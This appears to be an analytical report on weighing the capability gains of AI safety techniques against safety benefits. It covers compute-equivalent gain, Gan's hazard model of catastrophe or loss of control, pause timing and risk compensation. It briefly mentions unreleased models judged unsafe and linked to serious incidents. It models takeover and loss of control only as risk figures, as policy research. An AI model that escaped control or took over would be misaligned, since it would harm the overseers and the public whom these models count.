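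The tests have to be large to detect small gains. Suppose both copies answer the same 1,000 questions. The copy with the technique gets 60 right that the other gets wrong, and gets 40 wrong that the other gets right. Its accuracy is 2 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 4 points. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 15,000 questions. A paper that finds "no significant change" on a few hundred questions has not ruled out a gain that would matter to a developer.

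Safety researchers also tend to overlook capability gains. They usually want to show that their method doesn't make the model worse, so they stop once they find no alignment tax. Hendrycks and Mazeika set a harder test, which is whether anyone *could* use the method to increase capabilities. An investigator might test this by giving a few engineers a week to get the highest general scores they can with the method.

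### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 2 percentage points may be trivial on one test and remarkable on another. Compute-equivalent gain puts such results on a common scale by estimating how much more computing power a developer would need for training to get the same improvement without the technique. If reaching some score takes an amount of computing C without the technique and only C ÷ f with it, the compute-equivalent gain is f. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits the measure to Davidson and colleagues (2023), who used it for improvements made after a model's main training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses it to compare methods for the main training.

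To calculate it, an investigator needs to know how scores rise with computing power. Suppose models without the technique score 60, 64, 68 and 72 as the computing doubles each time. The technique lifts the smallest model from 60 to 66. Since each doubling is worth 4 points, those 6 points are worth one and a half doublings:

compute-equivalent gain = 2^(6 ÷ 4) = 2.8

The measured gain in capability depends on the test. Human raters preferred an InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model over a hundred times larger, so by their judgment RLHF had a compute-equivalent gain of roughly a hundred or more. But RLHF at first made translation worse, so its gain on that test was below 1. Investigators should report results on a range of tests chosen in advance.

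The gain can also depend on model size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* distinguishes methods that help at any scale from those that help large models a great deal but do little for small ones or even harm them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats f as a function of C instead of a fixed number. Safety techniques can show this pattern too. The sample conversations, for example, made small models write worse code and large models write better code. A laboratory that tests a method only on small models, which is cheaper, could report that it reduces capability when it would improve a frontier developer's larger models.

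The gain can be expressed as time by comparing it with the usual pace of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training multiply efficiency by about three each year. At that rate, a 2.8-fold gain is worth about 11 months of such improvements. It brings AI as a whole forward by less than that, because developers are also building larger computers and finding better methods for the main training. If all of these together multiplied effective computing power by ten each year, the same gain would be worth a little over five months.

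### From index points to days

A more direct conversion uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from models that took several of them, so the index can compare models that never took the same tests. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new data.

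Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. One point is therefore worth about 26 days:

365 ÷ 14 = 26.1

This rate has changed over time. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, so one point corresponds to about 46 days of progress in the earlier period and 24 in the later one. An investigator should use the rate for the period in which the technique took effect.

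Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek can serve as an example. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It built both on the same base model, but trained R1 to reason at length before answering. This was capability research, but the arithmetic would be the same for a safety technique. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7:

gain = 139.7 − 133.1 = 6.6 points

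time equivalent = 6.6 × 26.1 = 172 days

The scores are uncertain, with 90% ranges of 128.6 to 135.6 for V3 and 137.3 to 140.8 for R1. Comparing opposite ends of these ranges, the gain could be as small as 1.7 points or as large as 12.2, which is equivalent to 44 to 319 days. Most safety techniques probably change capability by much less than this, and the index is too coarse to detect a gain of one point. An investigator could measure a small gain better with paired tests, then look up how many index points usually correspond to a gain of that size.

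R1 did not bring the frontier of AI 172 days closer. OpenAI had released o1 the month before, and o1 scores 142.7. The immediate effect of a technique on the frontier is:

change in frontier = higher of (model with technique, best rival) − higher of (model without technique, best rival)

For R1 this is 142.7 − 142.7 = 0. DeepSeek had closed 172 days of the gap but was still about 77 days behind. Catching up can also matter, for instance if it frightens the leader into moving faster or gives more people access to a dangerous ability, but those effects need separate evidence. Cases like R1 are also common, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the average lag of Chinese models behind the American frontier at seven months.

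A gain in the leading model can also shrink. Its developer may already use a similar method, so the new one adds little. The developer might also have found the technique independently before its next release. And the gain may not carry over to the next model if that model learns the same skill in its main training.

Suppose a safety technique adds 2 index points to the model on which researchers tested it, worth 52 days. The leading developer would get only 1 point from it, because its existing methods already supply the rest. There is also a 50% chance that the developer would have had an equivalent technique by its next release anyway. The expected gain at the frontier is then:

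1 × 26 × 0.5 = 13 days

This estimate covers only the technical gain. The investigator has to separately estimate any days gained through higher sales. The account should list the original 52 days next to the 13, so that a reader who doubts either discount can replace it.

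## What a month of faster AI progress costs

To include an expected gain of 13 days in the account, an investigator has to know how much a month of acceleration changes the hazard. The hazard can rise or fall, because moving faster increases some dangers and reduces others.

### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is the danger per month of running a system of a given capability, since each month gives it more chances to do damage. Step hazard is the danger per gain in capability, which comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the second kind of risk "transition risk".

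Suppose developers run a system for ten months at a state hazard of 0.2% a month, then train a stronger one at a step hazard of 5%. The cumulative hazard is 0.07 (0.02 + 0.05). If they move on after five months instead, it is 0.06. Going faster is safer in this case because people spend less time exposed to the first system, and the step is equally dangerous at any speed.

Safety research can reverse the result. Suppose that safety knowledge grows by 0.1 units a month, and that each unit cuts all hazard to 37% of what it was (a factor of e^(−1)). The cumulative hazard is then:

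| | Stronger system after 10 months | Stronger system after 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| No safety research | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Safety knowledge grows by 0.1 a month | 0.031 | 0.038 |

With safety research, going faster raises the total, because researchers have had only half as long to learn before the dangerous step.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) studies the same question for technology in general. If the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, depends only on how advanced technology is, then cumulative hazard is the rate at each level of technology times the time spent there, summed over all levels. Moving through the levels faster lowers that sum unless it is infinite, in which case catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, which strengthens the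 case for speed.

The case can fail if protection arrives on a fixed schedule. In a version of their example, the hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative hazard grows without bound and the chance of survival falls to zero. AI safety only partly fits this example, because some protective work speeds up with AI and some, such as passing laws, doesn't.

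### Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published two papers in November 2026 that put numbers on this trade-off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the hazard per month as:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained, multiplied by the capability gained that month. S is safety knowledge, measured so that adding 0.69 units halves the hazard.

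The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its main inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. Both figures are the group's judgements, and Gan presents the results as a scenario, not an estimate. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

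Gan also has to estimate how quickly safety research reduces hazard. The AI Futures Project judged that strict safety rules would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats the rules as equivalent to a twelve-month pause and calculates that researchers would have to gain 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month during it to produce that reduction. At that rate, a year of research cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been.

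If AI arrives one month earlier, researchers have learned less by each stage, which adds 0.108 to cumulative hazard (H), but people spend less time exposed to dangerous systems, which removes 0.026. The value of a month is the net increase, 0.083 (the two components are rounded). Gan writes this as 8.3% a month, but it is a change in cumulative hazard, not in probability. It raises H from 1.386 (ln 4) to 1.469, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 77%.

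### How much a technique has to teach

A safety technique that brings arrival forward by a month can make up for it by adding safety knowledge. For small amounts, adding ΔS units of knowledge removes a fraction ΔS of the hazard. The technique breaks even when:

ΔS × H = value of a month

ΔS = 0.083 ÷ 1.386 = 0.06

The model's baseline safety research proceeds at 0.086 units a month, so the break-even of 0.06 units is about three weeks of research. It is less than a full month mainly because earlier arrival also shortens people's exposure. Three weeks of everything a leading laboratory learns about safety is still a lot for one paper to contribute, though a method that many later researchers build on could more easily reach it. For an acceleration of 13 days, the break-even is 0.026 units, or about nine days of research.

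Gan's figure would reverse the result of the invented account given earlier, which valued a month at 20 units when H was 1,200 units, or 1.7% of the total. In Gan's scenario, a month is worth 6% of the total (0.083 ÷ 1.386). At that rate, the two months of acceleration would add 144 units instead of 40, and the technique would raise the hazard by 64 units instead of lowering it by 40.

Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. When Gan refits the model to 25%, the value of a month falls to 0.017. But H also falls, to 0.288, so the break-even barely moves:

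ΔS = 0.017 ÷ 0.288 = 0.059

Someone who considers catastrophe less likely should assign less harm to each month of acceleration and less value to each unit of safety knowledge. Two people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can therefore still agree on whether a technique does more good than harm. They may disagree if the technique also adds a fixed amount of misuse.

The length of the dangerous period matters more. This table gives the break-even for each month of acceleration:

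| Scenario | H | Value of a month | Safety knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% over 18 months | 1.386 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| 25% over 18 months | 0.288 | 0.017 | 0.059 |
| 75% over 36 months | 1.386 | 0.104 | 0.075 |
| 75% over 9 months | 1.386 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| State hazard only, 1% a month for 18 months | 0.091 | −0.002 | −0.023 |

A shorter period packs the same danger into fewer months, so cutting exposure by a month saves more.

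The last row has no dangerous step, and its state hazard would stay at 1% a month if researchers learned nothing. Faster progress lowers the risk here because arriving a month earlier removes the final month of exposure, when safety knowledge has already cut the hazard to 0.2%. A technique could set safety research back by about eight days for each month of acceleration before it raised the risk.

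That result holds only if the danger ends when the most capable system arrives. Gan's main scenario assumes that it does, for example because a system still under control could help align its successors. If that most capable system stayed dangerous, its early arrival would only start the danger sooner, when people knew less about how to handle it.

The break-even also assumes that the knowledge comes before most of the danger and still applies to the systems that cause it. If half of the knowledge gained from a technique doesn't carry over to stronger AI systems, the technique has to produce twice as much to break even. The model doesn't directly estimate the harm from acceleration that happened years before AI could automate engineering. If safety researchers were learning more slowly then, losing a month of their work did less harm.

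### The missing measurement

All these figures depend on how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Gan (2026) stresses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. Gan accepts this as grounds for optimism but points out that it doesn't give regulators a figure for the hazard removed.

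The figure of 0.086 units a month comes from a single judgement, that strict rules would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If they cut it only to 60%, the same calculation gives 0.037 units a month, and the value of a month falls from 0.083 to about 0.02. If researchers learn less than about 0.021 units a month, a quarter of Gan's figure, the value becomes negative and faster progress lowers the risk. In this model, then, acceleration does little to raise the risk if safety research achieves little.

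Researchers could measure how much a year of safety work reduces deception or harmful answers in successive models. But these are surrogate endpoints, and nobody can check them against the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. Investigators should therefore report the account for several assumed levels of safety research productivity, including one low enough to make the value of a month negative.

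### When funding leaks into capability

Funders face the same trade-off with a whole research budget. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a hypothetical regulator that arranges cooperation between AI companies, charges them a fee and spends the money on alignment research. A share ρ of the funded work leaks, advancing capability instead of safety. The fund succeeds if safety research reaches the required level before the leading company is ready to release its system.

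Let *m* be the fund's spending and *a* the safety progress that each unit of spending buys if nothing leaks. Let *b* be the progress needed to keep up with AI development that would happen anyway, and *c* the extra progress needed for each unit of spending that leaks. In this simplified notation, the fund succeeds if:

a × (1 − ρ) × m > b + c × ρ × m

Moving the terms that contain *m* to one side gives:

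m × [a × (1 − ρ) − c × ρ] > b

Because *b* is positive, no budget is large enough unless the bracket is positive too. That requires:

ρ < a ÷ (a + c)

If *a* and *c* are both 1 and *b* is 10, the threshold is 50%. The fund has to spend more than 10 units if there is no leakage, more than 20 if leakage is 25%, and more than 50 if it is 40%. Above 50%, every extra unit of spending leaves safety further behind.

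This version treats the current rate of safety learning as if it had applied all along. In Kapelko's stricter version, safety has to build up over time, so quadrupling a large fund's budget only halves the time the fund needs, while the leaked work cuts the time available to about a quarter. With any leakage, increasing the budget eventually becomes counterproductive, although a moderate budget may still succeed.

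The threshold is useful in principle, but Kapelko's way of measuring ρ doesn't work. Kapelko takes it from the capabilities correlation in *Safetywashing*, which describes how scores on a benchmark vary across models. A correlation of 50% doesn't mean that half of the money advances capabilities. Several of the correlations in *Safetywashing* were also negative, which a share of spending can't be. To measure ρ, a funder would need to test systems with and without the funded techniques.

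The formula also assumes that each unit of work advances either safety or capability, but a technique such as RLHF can advance both. If every unit adds its full safety benefit and a share ρ also advances capability, the work is worth funding when ρ < a ÷ c. With *a* and *c* equal, this raises the threshold from 50% to 100%. If ρ exceeds *a* ÷ *c*, a larger budget won't help.

### Early months and late months

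A month of acceleration may do more harm at some times than at others. One argument for moving quickly now is that holding back creates overhang, the unused potential that builds up when hardware and algorithms improve but developers don't use them fully. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. When the pause ended, AI might advance in a sudden jump that is riskier than steady progress, and society would have had less practice with weaker systems. On this view, a safety technique that advances today's systems might make later progress smoother.

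Gan's scenario includes growing computing power, which offsets part of any delay. If laboratories cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 25%, the strongest system arrives only about four months later.

But developers don't have to use the accumulated computing power for a jump. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a laboratory that waits a year can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. The danger of overhang therefore depends on whether competitors or regulators would let a laboratory do this.

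Bostrom also expects late months to be worth more than early ones. Once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do virtually all intellectual work as well as people, safety researchers can study the actual system and use it in their research. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then a slowdown. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and pause before releasing it fully. If the pause really happened, acceleration before AGI would do little harm and might even help.

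In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan finds the opposite in the main scenario. The hazard that a short pause removes, per month of pause, is:

value of pausing = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of waiting

At the start of the period, this value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. It exceeds 0.083 because a pause at the start delays every later stage by a full month and exposes people only to the weakest system. The value then falls and is negative after month 15.9. By then the current system is already dangerous, and little hazard is left for new knowledge to prevent.

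Gan also tests when a laboratory should begin a twelve-month pause. Pausing at once is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of early knowledge is lost by the end, the best start is month 2.1. If both happen, the best start is month 9.2, but waiting until then reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. The case for pausing later therefore depends heavily on how much of today's safety knowledge will apply to stronger models, which researchers can partly test by trying old methods on new models.

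Waiting also means something different in each model. Bostrom's pause delays the full release of a finished system, while Gan's state hazard is the danger of a system in use. If developers could keep a finished system securely contained, a late pause would be less dangerous than Gan's figures imply.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability, even if that research depends on frontier models as systems to study and can use them as assistants. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have each generation of models for half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so they would have to do twice as much safety work each month to compensate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect less, since competition draws both people and AI systems into capability research.

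This is a good argument against a lasting increase in the speed of AI progress. It applies less to a technique that moves AI forward by two months once and leaves the later pace unchanged, because that shortens only one stage.

### What delay costs

Faster progress can also save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or five million a month, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well, and that it kills everyone with probability x. Launching it increases life expectancy if:

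(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. But the calculation compares launching immediately with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept a 97% risk when waiting would reduce it. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, the best delay is usually less than ten years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast and achieves little if safety hardly improves.

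Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years of life implies a death rate of about 2.5% a year, or 0.21% a month. If we ignore smaller effects, another month of delay benefits people alive today if it removes more than 0.0021 of cumulative hazard. Gan's values of 0.083 and 0.017 are both far higher. In the 75% scenario, the value of a month falls to 0.0025 only after the dangerous period has stretched from 18 months to 69.

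Someone who believed Gan's figures and expected a catastrophe to kill everyone could therefore accept Bostrom's ethical standard and still favour much slower progress. The answer again depends mainly on how much safety researchers learn in a month.

The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that Bostrom left out the effect on future generations. Including them would usually favour more delay, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while waiting a few years would take away only a small part of a long future. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says that the models alone don't imply any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls the timing.

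### A worked example from science

There is already an account for science as a whole that includes the benefits of progress. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether faster science does net good if it also helps people engineer deadly viruses sooner.

Clancy first considers a parent who can delay science by a year and cares about a child and a grandchild. If *d* is the extra chance of dying each year once the dangerous knowledge exists, then when that knowledge arrives a year earlier, each descendant loses a fraction *d* of a lifetime's welfare, or 2*d* in total. Only the grandchild benefits from the faster science, because discoveries take decades to spread.

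A year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25%, which Clancy values at 0.125% of lifetime welfare. It also adds about 0.19 years to an average life of 72.8 years, or 0.261%. The break-even risk is therefore:

d = (0.125% + 0.261%) ÷ 2 = 0.19%

Clancy's preferred, more detailed model puts the break-even at 0.12%. To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses a forecasting tournament in which 170 people, half experts and half generalists with good track records, debated long-term risks. Their forecasts imply an extra risk of 0.002% to 0.04% a year. Even the highest figure is a third of the break-even, so the benefits of science clearly outweigh the danger.

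The method suits AI because it finds the break-even point before anyone has to settle the forecasts. It also counts higher incomes and longer lives, which a measure of risk alone leaves out. A funder who wants to know whether a technique is good overall, and not just whether it lowers risk, would have to add the benefits of getting AI sooner. The funder couldn't take those benefits from Clancy's figures, because the study leaves out advanced AI, which companies develop largely outside academic science.

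Clancy's result becomes much less certain once the model includes human extinction. The experts' forecasts of annual extinction risk were about 140 times those of the generalists. In one version of the model, faster science does net harm under the experts' forecasts if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more than that for faster science to do net harm under the generalists' forecasts. Clancy leans towards the generalists' forecasts, and so towards faster science.

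## When safer systems are used more boldly

Risk compensation is the bolder use of something because it has become safer. It is also called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who reported it for cars in 1975. Bolder use can offset anywhere from almost none of a safety technique's benefit to more than all of it.

### Seat belts and racing drivers

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required cars to have seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. According to Essential Scholars (2023), Peltzman found that these rules did not reduce road deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. He attributed this to drivers driving more recklessly because they felt safer.

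Peltzman later called the study "a primitive piece of work" that a student today would have to redo (*Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*). Critics mostly accept that drivers respond to safety rules but disagree about how much. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the devices' protection far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation by drivers.

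Seat belt laws provide better evidence because US states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign that people drove less carefully when belted. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* reproduced their estimate that the laws cut deaths among people in cars by 4 to 6%, then added 22 years of data.

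Other researchers found no benefit from newer devices. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, about 270 of whom switched to a car with airbags and about 270 to one with antilock brakes. They found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they attribute this to faster driving. But they did not observe anyone's speed, and only 16 accidents in their sample caused an evident injury or worse, which is too few to detect the one-fifth or so reduction in injuries that engineers had expected from airbags.

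Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, explain why the question is hard to settle. Seat belts reduced the risk of death by 45% according to crash tests, which leave out how people drive. Police records include only drivers who crashed, so they miss the accidents that a device or a careful driver prevented. Careful drivers are also more likely to wear belts, which makes belts look more effective than they are. Laboratory tests of an AI safety technique, like crash tests, leave out how boldly people will use the system.

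Motor racing is easier to study, because officials record every race and the drivers are all highly skilled. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence of compensation in NASCAR, the American stock car series, where drivers crashed more as cars became safer. NZ Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?* reports that the drivers' chance of injury still fell. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. In Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

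Racing drivers probably compensate for safer cars more than ordinary drivers do, because a little extra speed can win a race but saves an ordinary driver only a few minutes. AI companies in close competition may be more like the racing drivers.

### A developer that chooses its own risk

The economist Philip Trammell built a simple model of risk compensation for AI in 2024. A developer chooses C, which combines how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. Other people have already done an amount S of safety work. The world survives with probability e^(−C/S), so the cumulative hazard H is C ÷ S. If the world survives, the developer's payoff is C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. If it doesn't, the payoff is 0. The developer therefore maximises:

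expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Increasing C by a small amount raises the payoff from survival but lowers the chance of survival. Per unit of C, the gain is e^(−C/S) and the loss is e^(−C/S) × (C + k) ÷ S. The developer does best where the two are equal:

1 = (C + k) ÷ S

C = S − k

If S is less than k, any deployment is too dangerous to be worthwhile, and the developer chooses C = 0.

Suppose k is 1. With 2 units of safety work, the developer chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1/2), or 61%. Doubling the safety work to 4 units makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer then chooses C = 3 and the chance of survival falls to e^(−3/4), or 47%.

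The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards, because accepting more danger in return for a much more valuable system raises its expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.89. Anyone who cares more about survival than the developer does, or gets less of the benefit, is worse off.

Whether safety work raises or lowers the chance of survival depends on k. If k is 0, the developer considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe. It then sets C equal to S, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work others do. Safety work raises that chance only if k is negative, meaning the developer considers life without AI even worse than the catastrophe. Most people would presumably put k above 0, in which case safety work lowers it.

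The size of the effect also depends on the formula for survival. If the probability of survival is 1 − C²/S, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers it only from 85% to 81%. So the model is more useful for identifying when safety work could backfire than for predicting by how much.

### When developers have room to go faster

The first version of the model lets the developer increase C without limit. In practice, money, computing power and the state of the technology all limit what a developer can do. This table shows the chance of survival when k is 1 and C has different limits:

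| Safety work, S | No limit on C | C at most 2 | C at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% | 72% |
| 4 | 47% | 61% | 78% |
| 8 | 42% | 78% | 88% |

When C is capped at 1, the developer reaches the cap at S = 2. Beyond that point, it can't respond to more safety work by going faster, so all of the additional work reduces risk. When C is capped at 2, survival first falls and then recovers as safety work increases.

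Trammell illustrates this pattern with aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying common. Later ones made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

Compensation is therefore large when developers are holding back because of danger and would gain a lot by going further, and small when they already go about as fast as they can. Safety work is most useful on systems that developers would release anyway, and most likely to backfire on systems they are withholding.

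This advice has a drawback, because the systems that developers hold back may be the ones that most need safety work. If a less careful company will release a similar system next year, work that makes it safer could still do much more good than harm.

### When rivals respond too

Competition gives developers another reason to trade a safety gain for performance. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this in the safety-performance tradeoff model, which the research group Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive web app. In the model, each company chooses a point on a curve showing the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so a company can have a safer system with the same performance or a better-performing system with the same safety. If its rivals choose performance, it may have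 to do the same to keep up, and this can cancel the whole safety benefit.

The model also has a performance boundary, beyond which further improvement is too expensive. Companies at the boundary can't respond to safety work by raising performance, so the work reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. Companies that are somewhat careful still have room to raise performance, so only a large safety improvement is sure to help.

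Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice, because this happens in the model only under quite restrictive assumptions. This is more optimistic than Trammell's result. The model also assumes that safety research does not extend the performance boundary. A technique with a large capability externality would extend it, giving companies at the boundary some room to respond.

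In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race by analysing the choices of 338 people paired online. Each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

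The winner could also suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that varied between groups. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%.

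Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Their main findings come from analyses they had not planned. In one of these, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, the estimates suggested that a player who was behind was less likely to choose Unsafe again. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would have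 behaved without a rival.

The experiment allows a rough estimate of compensation. Suppose a safety improvement lowers the maximum risk from 90% to 10%. If people still chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time, a typical winner's risk would fall from about 51% to 5.6%. With the bolder play the researchers observed, it falls to 6.4%, so compensation cancels less than 2% of the improvement. One likely reason is that players could go no faster than 1.5 steps a round and already went that fast more than half the time. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers recruited the 10% group later and from a different mix of countries. The players also risked only their own money, while an AI catastrophe would harm people who had no part in the race.

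### Disagreement about facts

In Trammell's model, everyone knows how dangerous the system is, and safety work backfires because the developer will accept more danger than other people would like. One objection is that AI developers and safety researchers want much the same things and differ mainly in how dangerous they think AI is. Many safety researchers also hope for great benefits from advanced AI and would accept some risk to get them. Trammell agrees that disagreement about facts may matter more, but still expects people who work on capabilities to care less, on average, about the distant future.

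Mistaken beliefs can make compensation worse or better. Suppose the developer thinks its system is as safe as if others had done twice as much safety work. It then chooses C = 2S − k, which is 3 when k = 1 and S = 2, and the true chance of survival is only 22%. Doubling the safety work to S = 4 lowers that chance to 17%. Correcting the developer's belief while keeping S at 2 raises it to 61%.

If developers are too optimistic, evidence about the remaining danger could do more good than another safety technique. Developers would also take fewer extra risks in response to a technique if it came with clear evidence of what it fails to prevent. Tests that make a system look safer than it is would lead them to take more.

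The source of the disagreement also affects what outsiders can do about it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares an outsider's beliefs and values but has to move quickly, perhaps because a rival is close behind. If this developer uses a safety gain to go faster, it may prevent a worse outcome, and the account should include the reduction in risk from the rival. If a developer shares the outsider's values but not their beliefs, evidence could persuade it to be more careful. If it has different values, outsiders need some way to put pressure on it, such as having valuable employees threaten to quit.

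Redwood Research adds that developers under pressure from regulators, the public or their own staff may choose whatever measures satisfy those groups. A safety technique could then persuade them to accept a release even if it barely reduces the danger. In that case, how convincing the technique looks may be a better predictor of how boldly developers act than how well it works.

### Are laboratories holding back?

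In 2024, Trammell thought safety concerns were doing little to hold AI developers back, because the systems were not very capable or dangerous, but expected this to change. Another reply to the model was that developers would probably never show meaningful restraint.

By late 2026 there was evidence of restraint, at least over public releases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believed release could be safe. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

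The companies' own statements partly support this. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security. But Mills's sources are anonymous, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. A company may also delay a release for other reasons, such as the cost of running the model.

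The evidence suggests that the companies restrain releases more than training. Both went on to build the stronger models, and both use models internally. In Trammell's terms, they seem to be well below their limit for public release but closer to it for development. A technique that makes a withheld model look safe enough to sell could therefore lead to a lot of risk compensation. One that makes internal use safer may lead to less, unless staff respond by giving the models more freedom.

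A model can be dangerous even if it is kept private. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The baseline for a withheld model should therefore include the danger it poses when only the company uses it. If a safety technique leads the company to release the model, only the additional danger counts as behavioural response.

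### Entering a range

An investigator can express compensation as a share of the benefit:

offset = hazard added by bolder use ÷ hazard removed if nobody changes behaviour

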